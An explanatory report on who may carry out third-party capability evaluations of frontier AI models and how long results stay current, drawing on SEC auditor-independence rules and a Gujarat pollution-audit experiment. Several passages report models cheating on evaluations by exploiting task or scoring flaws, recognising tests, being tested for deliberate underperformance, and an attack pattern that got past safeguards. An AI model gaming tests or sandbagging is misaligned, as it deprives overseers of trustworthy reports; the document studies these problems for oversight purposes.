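# Who may carry out third-party capability evaluations of frontier AI models, and how recent they must be

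## What third-party capability evaluations are and what decisions rest on them

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, especially in areas where it could cause severe harm, such as hacking or making biological weapons. Developers test their own frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day), and many also let outsiders test them. A third-party evaluator is a person or organization, separate from the developer, that tests the model or reviews the developer's own tests. Developers and governments use the results to judge how dangerous a model could be and who should have access to it.

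The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a test of this kind called "The Last Ones", in which a model attacks a simulated corporate network. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. The evaluators connect the model to software tools, give it a budget of up to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and count the steps it completes. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

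The simulated network has no defenders, and the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, and left open whether it could break into well-defended ones. Most capability results are similarly limited to one model, with certain tools and a certain budget, in a certain environment. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), AISI judged the science too new for an evaluation to certify a model as safe.

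### From a result to a decision

Developers usually set a capability threshold in advance, a level of ability that would make severe harm more likely. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, describes the next steps in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). If a model crosses the threshold in testing, the developer adds safeguards, checks whether they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or deployment. The developer may then release the model to everyone, release it with some abilities blocked or only to selected users, or keep it inside the company.

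Anthropic made several of these decisions about Mythos Preview. According to its *System Card* (2026), published alongside the model, early signs of strong capabilities led Anthropic to hold a 24-hour internal review before wide staff use began on February 24. Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, and in April Anthropic gave access only to a small number of partners, for defensive security work. Government institutes and other outsiders had also tested the model, and Anthropic used their results in its overall risk assessment.

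It is hard to say how much the tests influenced the decision to restrict Mythos Preview. Anthropic noted that its own safety policy did not require the restriction, and Axios's *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that the company had never formally planned to make this version generally available. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts as well, and skeptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pointed out that it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, but OpenAI launched it. Companies with similar scores can make different release decisions because they also consider safeguards, intended users and company policy.

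A broader count suggests that many outside findings lead to no visible decision. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Casper, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and classed 179 findings as significant risks. For 154 of these (86%), it found no public record of a specific and proportionate response, such as a new safeguard, that the company tied to the finding. Companies may fix problems without announcing it, so the true response rate could be higher, but outsiders can't check. As a partial remedy, France's evaluation institute has proposed that evaluators establish before testing which decision the work will inform and which results would change it, according to AISI's summary in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

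### The kinds of outside evaluator

Government institutes can use classified information, which private bodies can do only to a limited extent. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, see this as a reason for states to develop some tests themselves, but note that much of the work on biological risk needs no security clearance. The institutes also do not depend on developers' fees, but they can lack political backing or access, and can face pressure from within government. AISI's American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, was until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* that the center had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research,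 and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. Two former officials told the AP that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

These institutes also cannot count on seeing a model before its release. In *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Ticong (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before launch. The American framework for testing frontier models is voluntary too, and the government had not published it as of September 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

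Specialist research organizations can study one question across many companies' models for years and choose their own methods. Three of them are nonprofits: METR measures how long and difficult a task a model can complete on its own, SecureBio tests knowledge and skills in biology, and Transluce concentrates more on how models behave. Apollo Research also concentrates more on behavior. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its current work at OpenAI examines whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. These groups depend heavily on developers' cooperation. The METR page that carries *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports since 2023, 12 of them produced in partnership with the developer. METR produced the other three with no company involvement, and all three concern the Chinese models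 DeepSeek and Qwen.

Commercial firms can provide additional capacity for evaluations. In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside company to assess models on its behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reported that the arrangement would let developers of all sizes test a model once and share the results with institutes around the world. But Scale AI's main business was selling AI training data, so developers were its natural customers.

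Academics are well placed to repeat other people's experiments and to try methods that have no buyer yet. They often work without a contract with the developer, so they lack the protection a contract would give them. Speakers at a 2024 workshop asked for legal safe harbors so that researchers who probe a model in good faith do not risk liability (Stanford HAI, *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, 2024).

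### Independence, competence and audits

Independence means having no interests or relationships that could bias an evaluator's findings or appear to. It is separate from competence, which means having the skill, equipment and methods to detect a model's capabilities. A general auditing firm with no ties to AI companies may be unable to build a realistic network attack, while a small specialist group that can build an excellent one may need the tested company's next contract to pay its staff. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists other such ties, including shares in the developer that former employees still hold and the prospect of a later job there.

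Evaluators in a young field struggle to be both expert and independent, because the people who know how to test frontier models have mostly worked with the people who build them. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that people with the expertise will probably have crossed paths with developers in their careers. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it has disclosed that free access to models gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with developers, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with developers' employees. A rule that excluded everyone with such ties would leave few competent evaluators, but readers would have little reason to trust a reassuring result if the ties were ignored.

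An evaluation tests a model, whereas an audit examines whether a company's safety and security claims are accurate and whether its practices meet the relevant standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper by researchers from more than two dozen institutions, says outsiders currently have no reliable way to judge either of these things. For Mythos Preview, an evaluator would count the completed steps of the attack, and an auditor would check whether Anthropic really held its 24-hour review and what it did with the findings. The evaluator needs security experts and access to the model, while the auditor needs records, interviews and a standard to compare them with.

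Some work falls in between, such as reviewing a developer's test designs and reasoning without running the model. A reviewer might notice that a quiz on pathogens measures general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "assessment" for the wider judgment that draws on tests, documents and interviews, and "evaluation" for a single test within it.

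### Why use outsiders, and what it costs

Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence said at the 2024 workshop that without outsiders, companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". A developer gains from releasing its model, and it makes many small choices that affect the result, such as which tasks to include, how hard to push the model and how to interpret a score near the threshold. These choices can lean toward a reassuring answer even if no one falsifies anything. Outsiders also find problems that an honest developer misses. For instance, AISI's testers found a single attack pattern that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards across the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied.

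The drawback of outside evaluation is that evaluators know less about the model and have less access to it. The developer's staff have observed it throughout training and know which tools help it perform best. An outsider who wants to repeat one of their tests needs nearly the same version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules, and often cannot get them. Even a government evaluator can have incomplete access. When AISI studied cheating by models, it did not have the full written reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. One attempt to narrow this gap is to use embedded evaluators, who work inside the developer with access close to an employee's.

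Time is often the tightest limit. SecureBio had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release, one fewer than the two had agreed, NPR reported. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20, according to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. In AISI's 2024 figures, automated tests took a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, and thorough work by human experts could take several weeks. An evaluator can notice an obvious jump in capability in four days, but finding that a model lacks some dangerous ability takes much more searching.

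### How a result goes out of date

Even a good evaluation describes a particular model on a particular test, and both the model and the test can change. An evaluation is current if it is recent enough, and the model it tested is close enough to the version in use, for the result to count as evidence now. The report's date is only a rough guide to whether the evaluation is current. Researchers can estimate how long a result will hold from the pace of progress, but a result can also become outdated suddenly in four ways.

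The developer may change the model. Developers save versions, called checkpoints, throughout training, and a later checkpoint may carry the same name as an earlier one. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier checkpoint. With only ten attempts, a gap of that size could be luck, but the newer checkpoint also solved a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before.

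Elicitation may improve while the model stays the same. Elicitation means using prompts, tools, extra training and computing time to bring out the most a model can do. When AISI raised the token budget on its simulated attacks from 10 million to 100 million, performance rose by up to 59%, and it was still rising at the highest budget. A low score from last year may therefore reflect the tools and budget used then. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report such scores as a lower bound on what the model can do.

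An evaluation can become outdated when a model's use or safeguards change, even if the model itself does not. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Mythos lets vetted researchers do work that Fable blocks. A test of Fable with its safeguards on would show what the public can get from it, but would no longer apply to a user whom Anthropic moved to Mythos. A model that was harmless as a chatbot may also need another test once it can search the web or run programs.

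Finally, the test itself may decay:

- Its answers may leak into a model's training data, or the model may find them online during the test, so that a high score reflects memory or a search.
- Models may outgrow it. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's standard cyber suite on every attempt, which leaves the suite unable to show how much further its abilities go.
- A model may recognize that it is under test and behave differently. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform, by suggesting that high scores could block its deployment, and found clear signs that the model suspected a test in 52% of those samples. It still answered correctly.
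- A model may cheat. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a human about 13 hours, then cut the figure to about 6 after removing successes that came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI reported in July 2026 that every model it had checked for cheating attempted it at least some of the time.

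## Independence rules in financial and environmental auditing

Financial auditing has long had rules on who may check a company and how old the evidence may be. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares and bonds to the public, sets these rules in its accounting code, Regulation S-X. Rule 2-01 covers the independence of auditors, and Rule 3-12 covers the age of financial statements. Neither rule covers AI evaluators, but *Frontier AI Auditing* draws on the same system when it recommends an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the nonprofit that oversees US audit firms.

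### What disqualifies an auditor

Under the general standard in Rule 2-01 of the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, auditors are not independent if they are incapable of objective and impartial judgment on all issues in the audit, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think they are. An honest auditor can therefore fail the standard because of how a relationship looks. The SEC first considers whether the relationship gives auditor and client a shared or conflicting interest, has auditors checking their own work, or makes them act as the client's managers, employees or advocates.

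The rule then gives a deliberately incomplete list of specific ties that break independence. The PCAOB's *ET Section 100*, a professional standard, also warns that nobody can list every circumstance that might raise doubts about independence. Most of the bans apply to the audit firm and to what the SEC calls "covered persons": the audit team, the people who supervise it or check its quality, the partners in the lead partner's office, and any partner or manager who does ten or more hours of other work for the client.

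Covered persons and their firm may not own any of the client's shares or bonds directly. They may hold these securities through a diversified fund if they own no more than 5% of the fund. An investment in a fund that is not diversified counts as a direct investment in the client if the client makes up 20% or more of the fund's holdings. Covered persons and their firm also may not borrow from the client, except for some ordinary loans such as a car loan on the lender's normal terms. Someone who inherits shares in the client has 30 days to sell them. An auditor with a new client can sell any shares in it before signing the contract or starting work, whichever comes first.

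Nobody may work for the audit firm and the client at the same time. An auditor who leaves for a senior finance post at the client faces a one-year cooling-off period. The firm loses its independence if that person served on the audit team in the year before the current audit began. The SEC makes exceptions for mergers, emergencies and most people who worked ten hours or less on the audit. A client's former employee may join the audit firm at once, but may not take part in or influence the audit of any period in which they worked for the client. An AI evaluator could follow the same principle by keeping a developer's former employees off evaluations of any model they helped build. The restriction might last a few months or several years, depending on how long the model stays in use. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods in both directions.

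Other paid work for the client can also disqualify an auditor. Audit firms may not keep a client's books, design its financial information systems, value its assets, do its actuarial work or run its internal audit, unless it is reasonable to conclude that the audit will not examine the results. They may not act as its managers, recruit its executives, trade securities for it or represent it in legal matters. An evaluator hired to attack safeguards it had designed for a developer would have the same kind of conflict of interest, because a harsh result would reflect badly on its own work.

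The SEC also bans contingent fees, meaning any payment that depends on what the auditor finds. The fee may vary with how complex the work is. Under such a rule, a developer could not pay an evaluator extra for concluding that a model falls below a capability threshold.

The lead partner on a company's audit and the partner who reviews its quality must leave that audit after five consecutive years and stay off it for five more. Other partners with significant roles may serve for seven years and must then stay off it for two. Small audit firms are exempt from rotation if the PCAOB reviews each affected audit at least every three years. A five-year limit would have had little effect on frontier AI evaluations so far, since METR's list of evaluation reports starts in 2023. The small-firm exemption may be the more useful precedent, because a specialist group with only a handful of qualified people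 could accept outside review of its work instead of replacing them.

### Two circles of relatives

In 2000 the SEC's *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements* updated the treatment of relatives' investments and jobs. Rule 2-01 now defines two groups of relatives. "Immediate family" means a spouse or equivalent partner and any dependents. "Close family" also includes parents, siblings and nondependent children.

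The ban on owning even a single share of the client extends to a covered person's immediate family. For other close relatives, the SEC's ban applies only if the relative controls the client or has reported owning more than 5% of its shares. The employment rule covers all close relatives, but only for certain jobs. They may not hold an "accounting role", which carries more than minimal influence over the client's accounting records or the people who prepare them. Nor may they hold a "financial reporting oversight role", which carries influence over the financial statements, such as director, chief executive or finance chief.

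Suppose an auditor works on the yearly audit of a retailer, and her sister is a clerk who loads trucks at the retailer's warehouse. Sisters are close family, but the clerk's job gives her no influence over the accounts, so the auditor can stay on the audit. The clerk can also own some of the retailer's shares. The case would be less clear if the clerk entered the stock counts, because unsold goods are an asset on the balance sheet.

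Years later the sister becomes the retailer's finance chief. That job is on the SEC's list of oversight roles, so the audit firm is not independent while the auditor is a covered person. The firm can avoid this by taking the auditor off the audit before her sister starts. But if the auditor is a partner in the lead partner's office, leaving the team is not enough, because every partner there is a covered person. If the sister served as finance chief from October to December and then resigned, the auditor still could not work on the audit of that year's accounts, even if the work began after the resignation.

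Under the same rules, an evaluator's whole organization would lose its independence if she tested a model's hacking ability while her husband owned any shares in the developer, because he is immediate family. To prevent this, he could sell the shares before the organization signed a first contract or began planning the tests. Otherwise, the organization would have to move her to other work, and she could not supervise the testers. If she had not known about the shares, the organization could keep its independence by correcting the problem promptly, provided it already had a good system for finding such conflicts.

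Selling may be difficult if the developer is a private company. The SEC gives some relatives of auditors 30 days, from when they have the right to sell, to dispose of shares they unavoidably received through an employer's pay plan. But this exception does not cover the families of people on the audit team or in its chain of command. Under the same rule, an evaluator whose spouse works for the developer and holds its shares would have to stay out of the testing.

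The rules on close family fit AI developers less well. If an evaluator's sister owned 0.1% of a developer worth $100 billion, she would have $100 million at stake, yet her holding would be far below the 5% limit. Whoever adapted the rules would also have to decide which jobs correspond to an accounting role. People who train the model, run its internal safety tests or decide on its release clearly influence what the evaluator is checking, while a cafeteria worker does not. A researcher on an unrelated product is a less clear case. In such cases, an evaluator would have to use the general standard and ask what an informed outsider would think. The same is true of close friendships, which neither category of relatives covers, and of AI models that grade related models.

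### How securities law dates evidence

Rule 3-12 limits how old financial statements can be when a company registers securities for sale or sends shareholders the documents for a vote. Their age runs from the date of the balance sheet, which lists what the company owned and owed that day, to the day the company expects the registration to take effect or plans to mail the documents. According to FindLaw's copy of the rule, larger companies (the SEC's "accelerated" and "large accelerated" filers) must update the statements once they are 130 days old, and other companies once they are 135 days old. A large company could use a March 31 balance sheet for a registration that took effect on August 7, but not on August 8.

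To update the filing, the company must supply a newer balance sheet, along with income and cash-flow statements for the months since its last annual accounts and for the same months a year earlier. None of these statements has to be audited. Investors therefore get a thorough check of the last full year and a lighter check of the months since.

The limits are different around the end of a fiscal year, when the audit of the annual accounts is still under way. A large company can use its third-quarter figures for up to 60 days after the year ends, and the smallest companies have 90. The SEC's *General Instructions as to Financial Statements* limits this grace period to companies that have filed their required reports, expect a profit for the year just ended, and made a profit in at least one of the two years before that. Other companies must supply the new audited accounts after 45 days. A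 company that was not previously subject to the SEC's reporting requirements cannot rely on audited statements more than one year and 45 days old when its registration takes effect. Investment funds have a longer limit of 245 days for their interim figures.

The 130- and 135-day limits seem to reflect how often companies report. A quarter lasts about 90 days, and companies then have 40 or 45 days, depending on their size, to file a quarterly report, so newer figures should be ready at about the time the old ones expire. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead. The National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting* (2026) explains that the plan would fold Rule 3-12 into a neighboring rule and change the age limits, because half-yearly figures could otherwise count as stale. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) still listed the plan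 as a proposal at the end of July. Another proposal from May would abolish the "accelerated filer" category, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*, so the division between 130 and 135 days may change too.

The most useful part of Rule 3-12 for AI evaluations may be that it measures a balance sheet's age from the balance sheet date, not from when the auditor signed the report. Evaluators could likewise date a capability evaluation from the checkpoint they tested. Otherwise a slow report on an old checkpoint would look newer than a quick report on the current one. Evaluators could also copy the system of light updates by running a short set of automated tests on each later checkpoint between full evaluations.

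The day limits do not transfer well to AI evaluations. AISI's first results on Mythos Preview were out of date about a month later, when it reported on a newer checkpoint. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically once a key assumption no longer holds. For example, an evaluation of a model without web access would lapse when the developer gave the model web access, even if the evaluation was only a week old. The paper also recommends periodic deep assessments of slow-moving matters such as company governance, reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

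### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

Under Rule 2-01, the client still pays the auditor, which is a large conflict of interest. A committee of the client's board has to approve the contract, but the client can replace an auditor whose findings it dislikes. Partner rotation does not change this, since the audit firm can keep the client indefinitely. When US lawmakers reformed auditing in 2002, they considered requiring companies to rotate audit firms. Three former SEC chairmen supported the idea, but it did not become law.

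In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, to test what happens when plants no longer hire and pay their own auditors. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire and pay a private auditor, who visited three times a year to measure emissions. The scheme already had safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike them off for false reports, and no audit firm could stay with a plant for more than three years in a row.

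These safeguards did not work. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300), and plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system, which had four parts:

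- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically within ten days or so. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

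The other plants continued to hire and pay their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to some of these control plants so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty under the two systems.

At the control plants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings sat just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The pattern was especially clear for particulates, a form of air pollution. This is the share of particulate readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit:

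| | Auditors' readings | Back-check readings |
|---|---|---|
| Control plants | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, though the particulate figures show that some remained. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come just from better firms joining the scheme.

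About six months after the last audit visits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the control plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues connect this to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. Part of the estimated effect comes from a few control plants with very high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to about 0.11 standard deviations.

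The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most. Every plant under the new system had a randomly assigned auditor, central payment and back-checks together, and there were too few plants to test different combinations in separate groups. The accuracy bonus started a year later than the rest, and the pollution levels that auditors reported jumped at that point, which suggests that the bonus helped. But this is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because something else could have changed at the same time.

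Duflo and colleagues doubt that the parts of the Gujarat audit reform would work well alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, even with a flat fee or occasional back-checks. Without back-checks, auditors paid a higher fee might keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements. Proposals to pool the funding of AI evaluators adopt only the central payment, so the Gujarat results are encouraging but do not show that pooled funding is enough.

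### Why AI evaluations are harder to re-measure

The back-checks worked because everyone agreed on what to measure. A college could test the same chimney or drain as the auditor, using the same standard procedure, and compare the two readings. Emissions vary somewhat from day to day, but a large and consistent gap pointed to false reporting.

There is no comparable quantity for a model's ability to hack a network or help make a weapon. Two honest evaluators can get very different scores from the same checkpoint because they use different elicitation methods. They can also disagree about whether to count successes achieved by cheating, a choice that greatly changed METR's estimate for GPT-5.4. A higher score from a second evaluator would therefore not show that the first had been dishonest or careless.

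Another evaluator could still do a limited back-check by rerunning the same tests on the same checkpoint with the same settings. This would expose invented or selectively reported results, but it would not reveal a dangerous ability that the original tests were too weak to find. An accuracy bonus could make evaluators more likely to miss such abilities, because those paid more for agreeing with each other would have a reason to avoid unusual methods that might uncover something new.

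Random assignment would also be harder for AI evaluations than it was in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year, all certified for the same routine measurements. Only a few organizations can test a frontier model for biological or cyber risks, and their skills differ. A lottery would prevent developers from choosing their evaluators, but it could assign a group that studies deceptive behavior to test a model's knowledge of pathogens. A central body could instead choose among the qualified evaluators in each field, although some fields may have only one or two.

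Gujarat's regulator could also act on what the auditors found. It had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment, so a truthful report could cost the owner money. AI developers mostly decide for themselves how to respond to outside findings. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries. The effect on pollution seems the least likely to carry over to AI, since it depended on penalties as well as honest auditors.

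## Standards written by evaluators, auditors and developers

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on safety practices. But NPR, reporting on the pledge, noted that evaluators have no uniform set of rules. Where no law specifies who is independent or competent, developers and evaluators can turn to three voluntary documents, written by groups with different interests.

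The Frontier Model Forum published the oldest of these standards in August 2025. Its members are developers, who have reason to want control over when outsiders test their models and what those outsiders see. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, published its AEF-1 standard. Evaluators gain from rules that secure their access and their control over findings, and from independence rules that they can easily meet. *Frontier AI Auditing* followed in January 2026. Many of its authors work in universities or policy research, and others work for organizations that could carry out the audits it calls for, such as METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions.

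AEF-1 and *Frontier AI Auditing* also have people in common. Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum and co-wrote the paper. The paper's several approving citations of AEF-1 are therefore not outside endorsements.

### AEF-1 and its critics

The standard's full title is *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as a standard and checklist. Evaluators and developers have usually negotiated each contract separately and in confidence, and the AI Evaluator Forum wants them to start from a common set of terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* attributes these conditions to AEF-1:

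- The evaluator's pay may not depend on what it finds.
- The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer.
- The evaluator must be free to choose its own methods, and not just check results that the developer obtained with methods of its own choosing.

Disclosure alone would improve on common practice. *Audit Cards* (2025) examined existing evaluation reports and found that most left out the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and type and level of access. If a report doesn't describe this access, a reader can't tell whether an evaluator failed to find a dangerous ability because the model lacked it or because the developer had left the safeguards on.

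Joe Bak-Coleman, a critic of the AI Evaluator Forum, thinks the standard's rules on conflicts of interest are far too weak. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he argues that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also objects that the standard requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's ownership stake but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator.

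Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with a hypothetical family. A brother and sister found an AI company and ask their father to invest. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organization with money from his father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with new shares to replace the ones he gave up. The SEC's rules would disqualify an auditor in his position if his sister controlled the company or served as its chief executive. Bak-Coleman considers AEF-1 lenient toward family, friends and colleagues.

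Some of these gaps would be easy to close. The AI Evaluator Forum has since become stricter about embedded evaluators. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would bar any frontier AI company, including a competitor of the developer being evaluated, from owning or governing an embedded evaluator's organization. Banning evaluators from discussing jobs with a developer while they evaluate it would also be only a small burden on them.

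Future access is harder to protect. An evaluator may worry that a developer won't let it test the next model if its report is harsh, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot prevent this. *Frontier AI Auditing* raises the same concern, and METR has acknowledged a similar incentive in its own work. Disclosing this pressure informs readers but doesn't remove it. A contract for one evaluation can do little to secure access for the next as long as developers choose whom to admit.

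Evaluators that refuse developers' money also have the difficulty of finding other funding. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members rely on philanthropy linked to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety. He also describes overlapping staff. For example, a METR board member was previously a founding advisor to Transluce, and the chief executive of another member, Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. In his view, AEF-1 also lets an evaluator's donors keep their stakes in AI companies secret. Ties like these mean that a fairly small community has written rules for itself, though they do not show that any particular evaluation was biased. Evaluators could at least publish their main donors' AI holdings.

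### Shares, fees and former employees

*Frontier AI Auditing* appeared alongside the launch of AVERI, a nonprofit institute that a former OpenAI policy chief founded to promote independent audits, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). The paper's proposed rules are closer to those of financial auditing. Besides cooling-off periods, it recommends public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, and strict separation between auditing and other services such as consulting. It also recommends that audit firms not rely on any one client for much of their revenue.

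Other professions often set that last limit at 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. The paper leaves the figure for AI open, because there are so few frontier developers that a specialist firm could hardly avoid exceeding such a limit. By the paper's rough estimate, a moderately thorough audit would cost $1 million or more, so a firm that did one a year would need at least $10 million in total yearly fees to stay within a 10% limit. A large accounting firm could manage that, but a small group of AI specialists would need many other clients or a higher limit.

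The authors also doubt that a ban on results-based pay is enough, since an auditor may still hope for the client's next contract. They call for progress by the end of 2026 toward payment models in which auditors do not depend directly on the companies they audit. Koivula and Tlaie had already proposed a common fund to which frontier developers would contribute. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, would convene the founding members and supply the first money. The fund would weaken the tie between a developer and its evaluator, but if the Forum also helped choose which evaluators the fund paid, evaluators would have a reason to please the industry.

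The paper's rule on shares is more lenient than the SEC's, which bans the whole audit team from holding them. The paper bars only lead auditors from directly holding shares in the developer they audit. Lead auditors must also disclose indirect conflicts, which could include a stake held through an investment fund. Everyone else on the audit may keep their shares if they disclose them.

The authors justify the difference by the shortage of experts, many of whom hold shares in developers and may be unable to sell them quickly. For the same reason, they would relax a long cooling-off period if it proved too restrictive. A recent employee of a developer could then work on the audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, but could not lead it. The audit firm would have to justify any such exception and disclose it prominently.

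This objection to strict bans is convincing only for some kinds of work. Someone who knows how a developer's training system works has probably worked there or at a competitor. Biologists and network security specialists usually learned their trade elsewhere, so a ban on owning shares would exclude fewer of them. A ban would also apply to each developer separately. A former OpenAI researcher with OpenAI shares could still test Google's models, though she would then have a financial interest in making a competitor look bad.

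The compromise is weakest when the lead auditor can't check the specialist's work. Suppose a subcontractor who owns $2 million of the developer's shares runs the only test of whether a model can help make a pathogen. A lead auditor who owns no shares but is not a biologist may have to accept his conclusion. The authors recognize that a lead auditor could become a front for a subcontractor who does all the work. They suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. A second biologist without shares could also review the test design and raw results, which would take far less time than repeating the work.

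### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify, given how thorough it was. A high level does not mean that the company is safe, because an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor.

- AAL-1, or limited assurance, covers one AI system and typically takes a few weeks. Auditors test several versions of the model, turn certain safeguards on and off, and read a small number of internal documents, but they largely take the company's word for the rest. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and will probably miss those that need sophisticated elicitation. There is no monitoring afterward, and the authors expect the conclusions to go out of date quickly.
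- AAL-2, or moderate assurance, takes at least several months and extends to the company's practices. Auditors rerun a sample of the developer's own evaluations, interview staff, and investigate whether the model underperforms on purpose. They also do a limited amount of continuous monitoring, which includes checking that the model they tested is the one the company deployed. They could still miss a secret training run.
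- AAL-3, or high assurance, requires a lead auditor who stays for several years and may examine anything in the company, including the models' inner workings. Automated systems watch for changes in the models' behavior and in the use of computing power, and a certification loses its force when something important changes. Someone other than the audited company must pay.
- AAL-4, or very high assurance, is continuous. Several independently chosen teams use tamper-evident records and surprise inspections to catch even a company that is determined to deceive them. The authors think this level might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety.

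The authors recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026, and thought that AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Their rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1 and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

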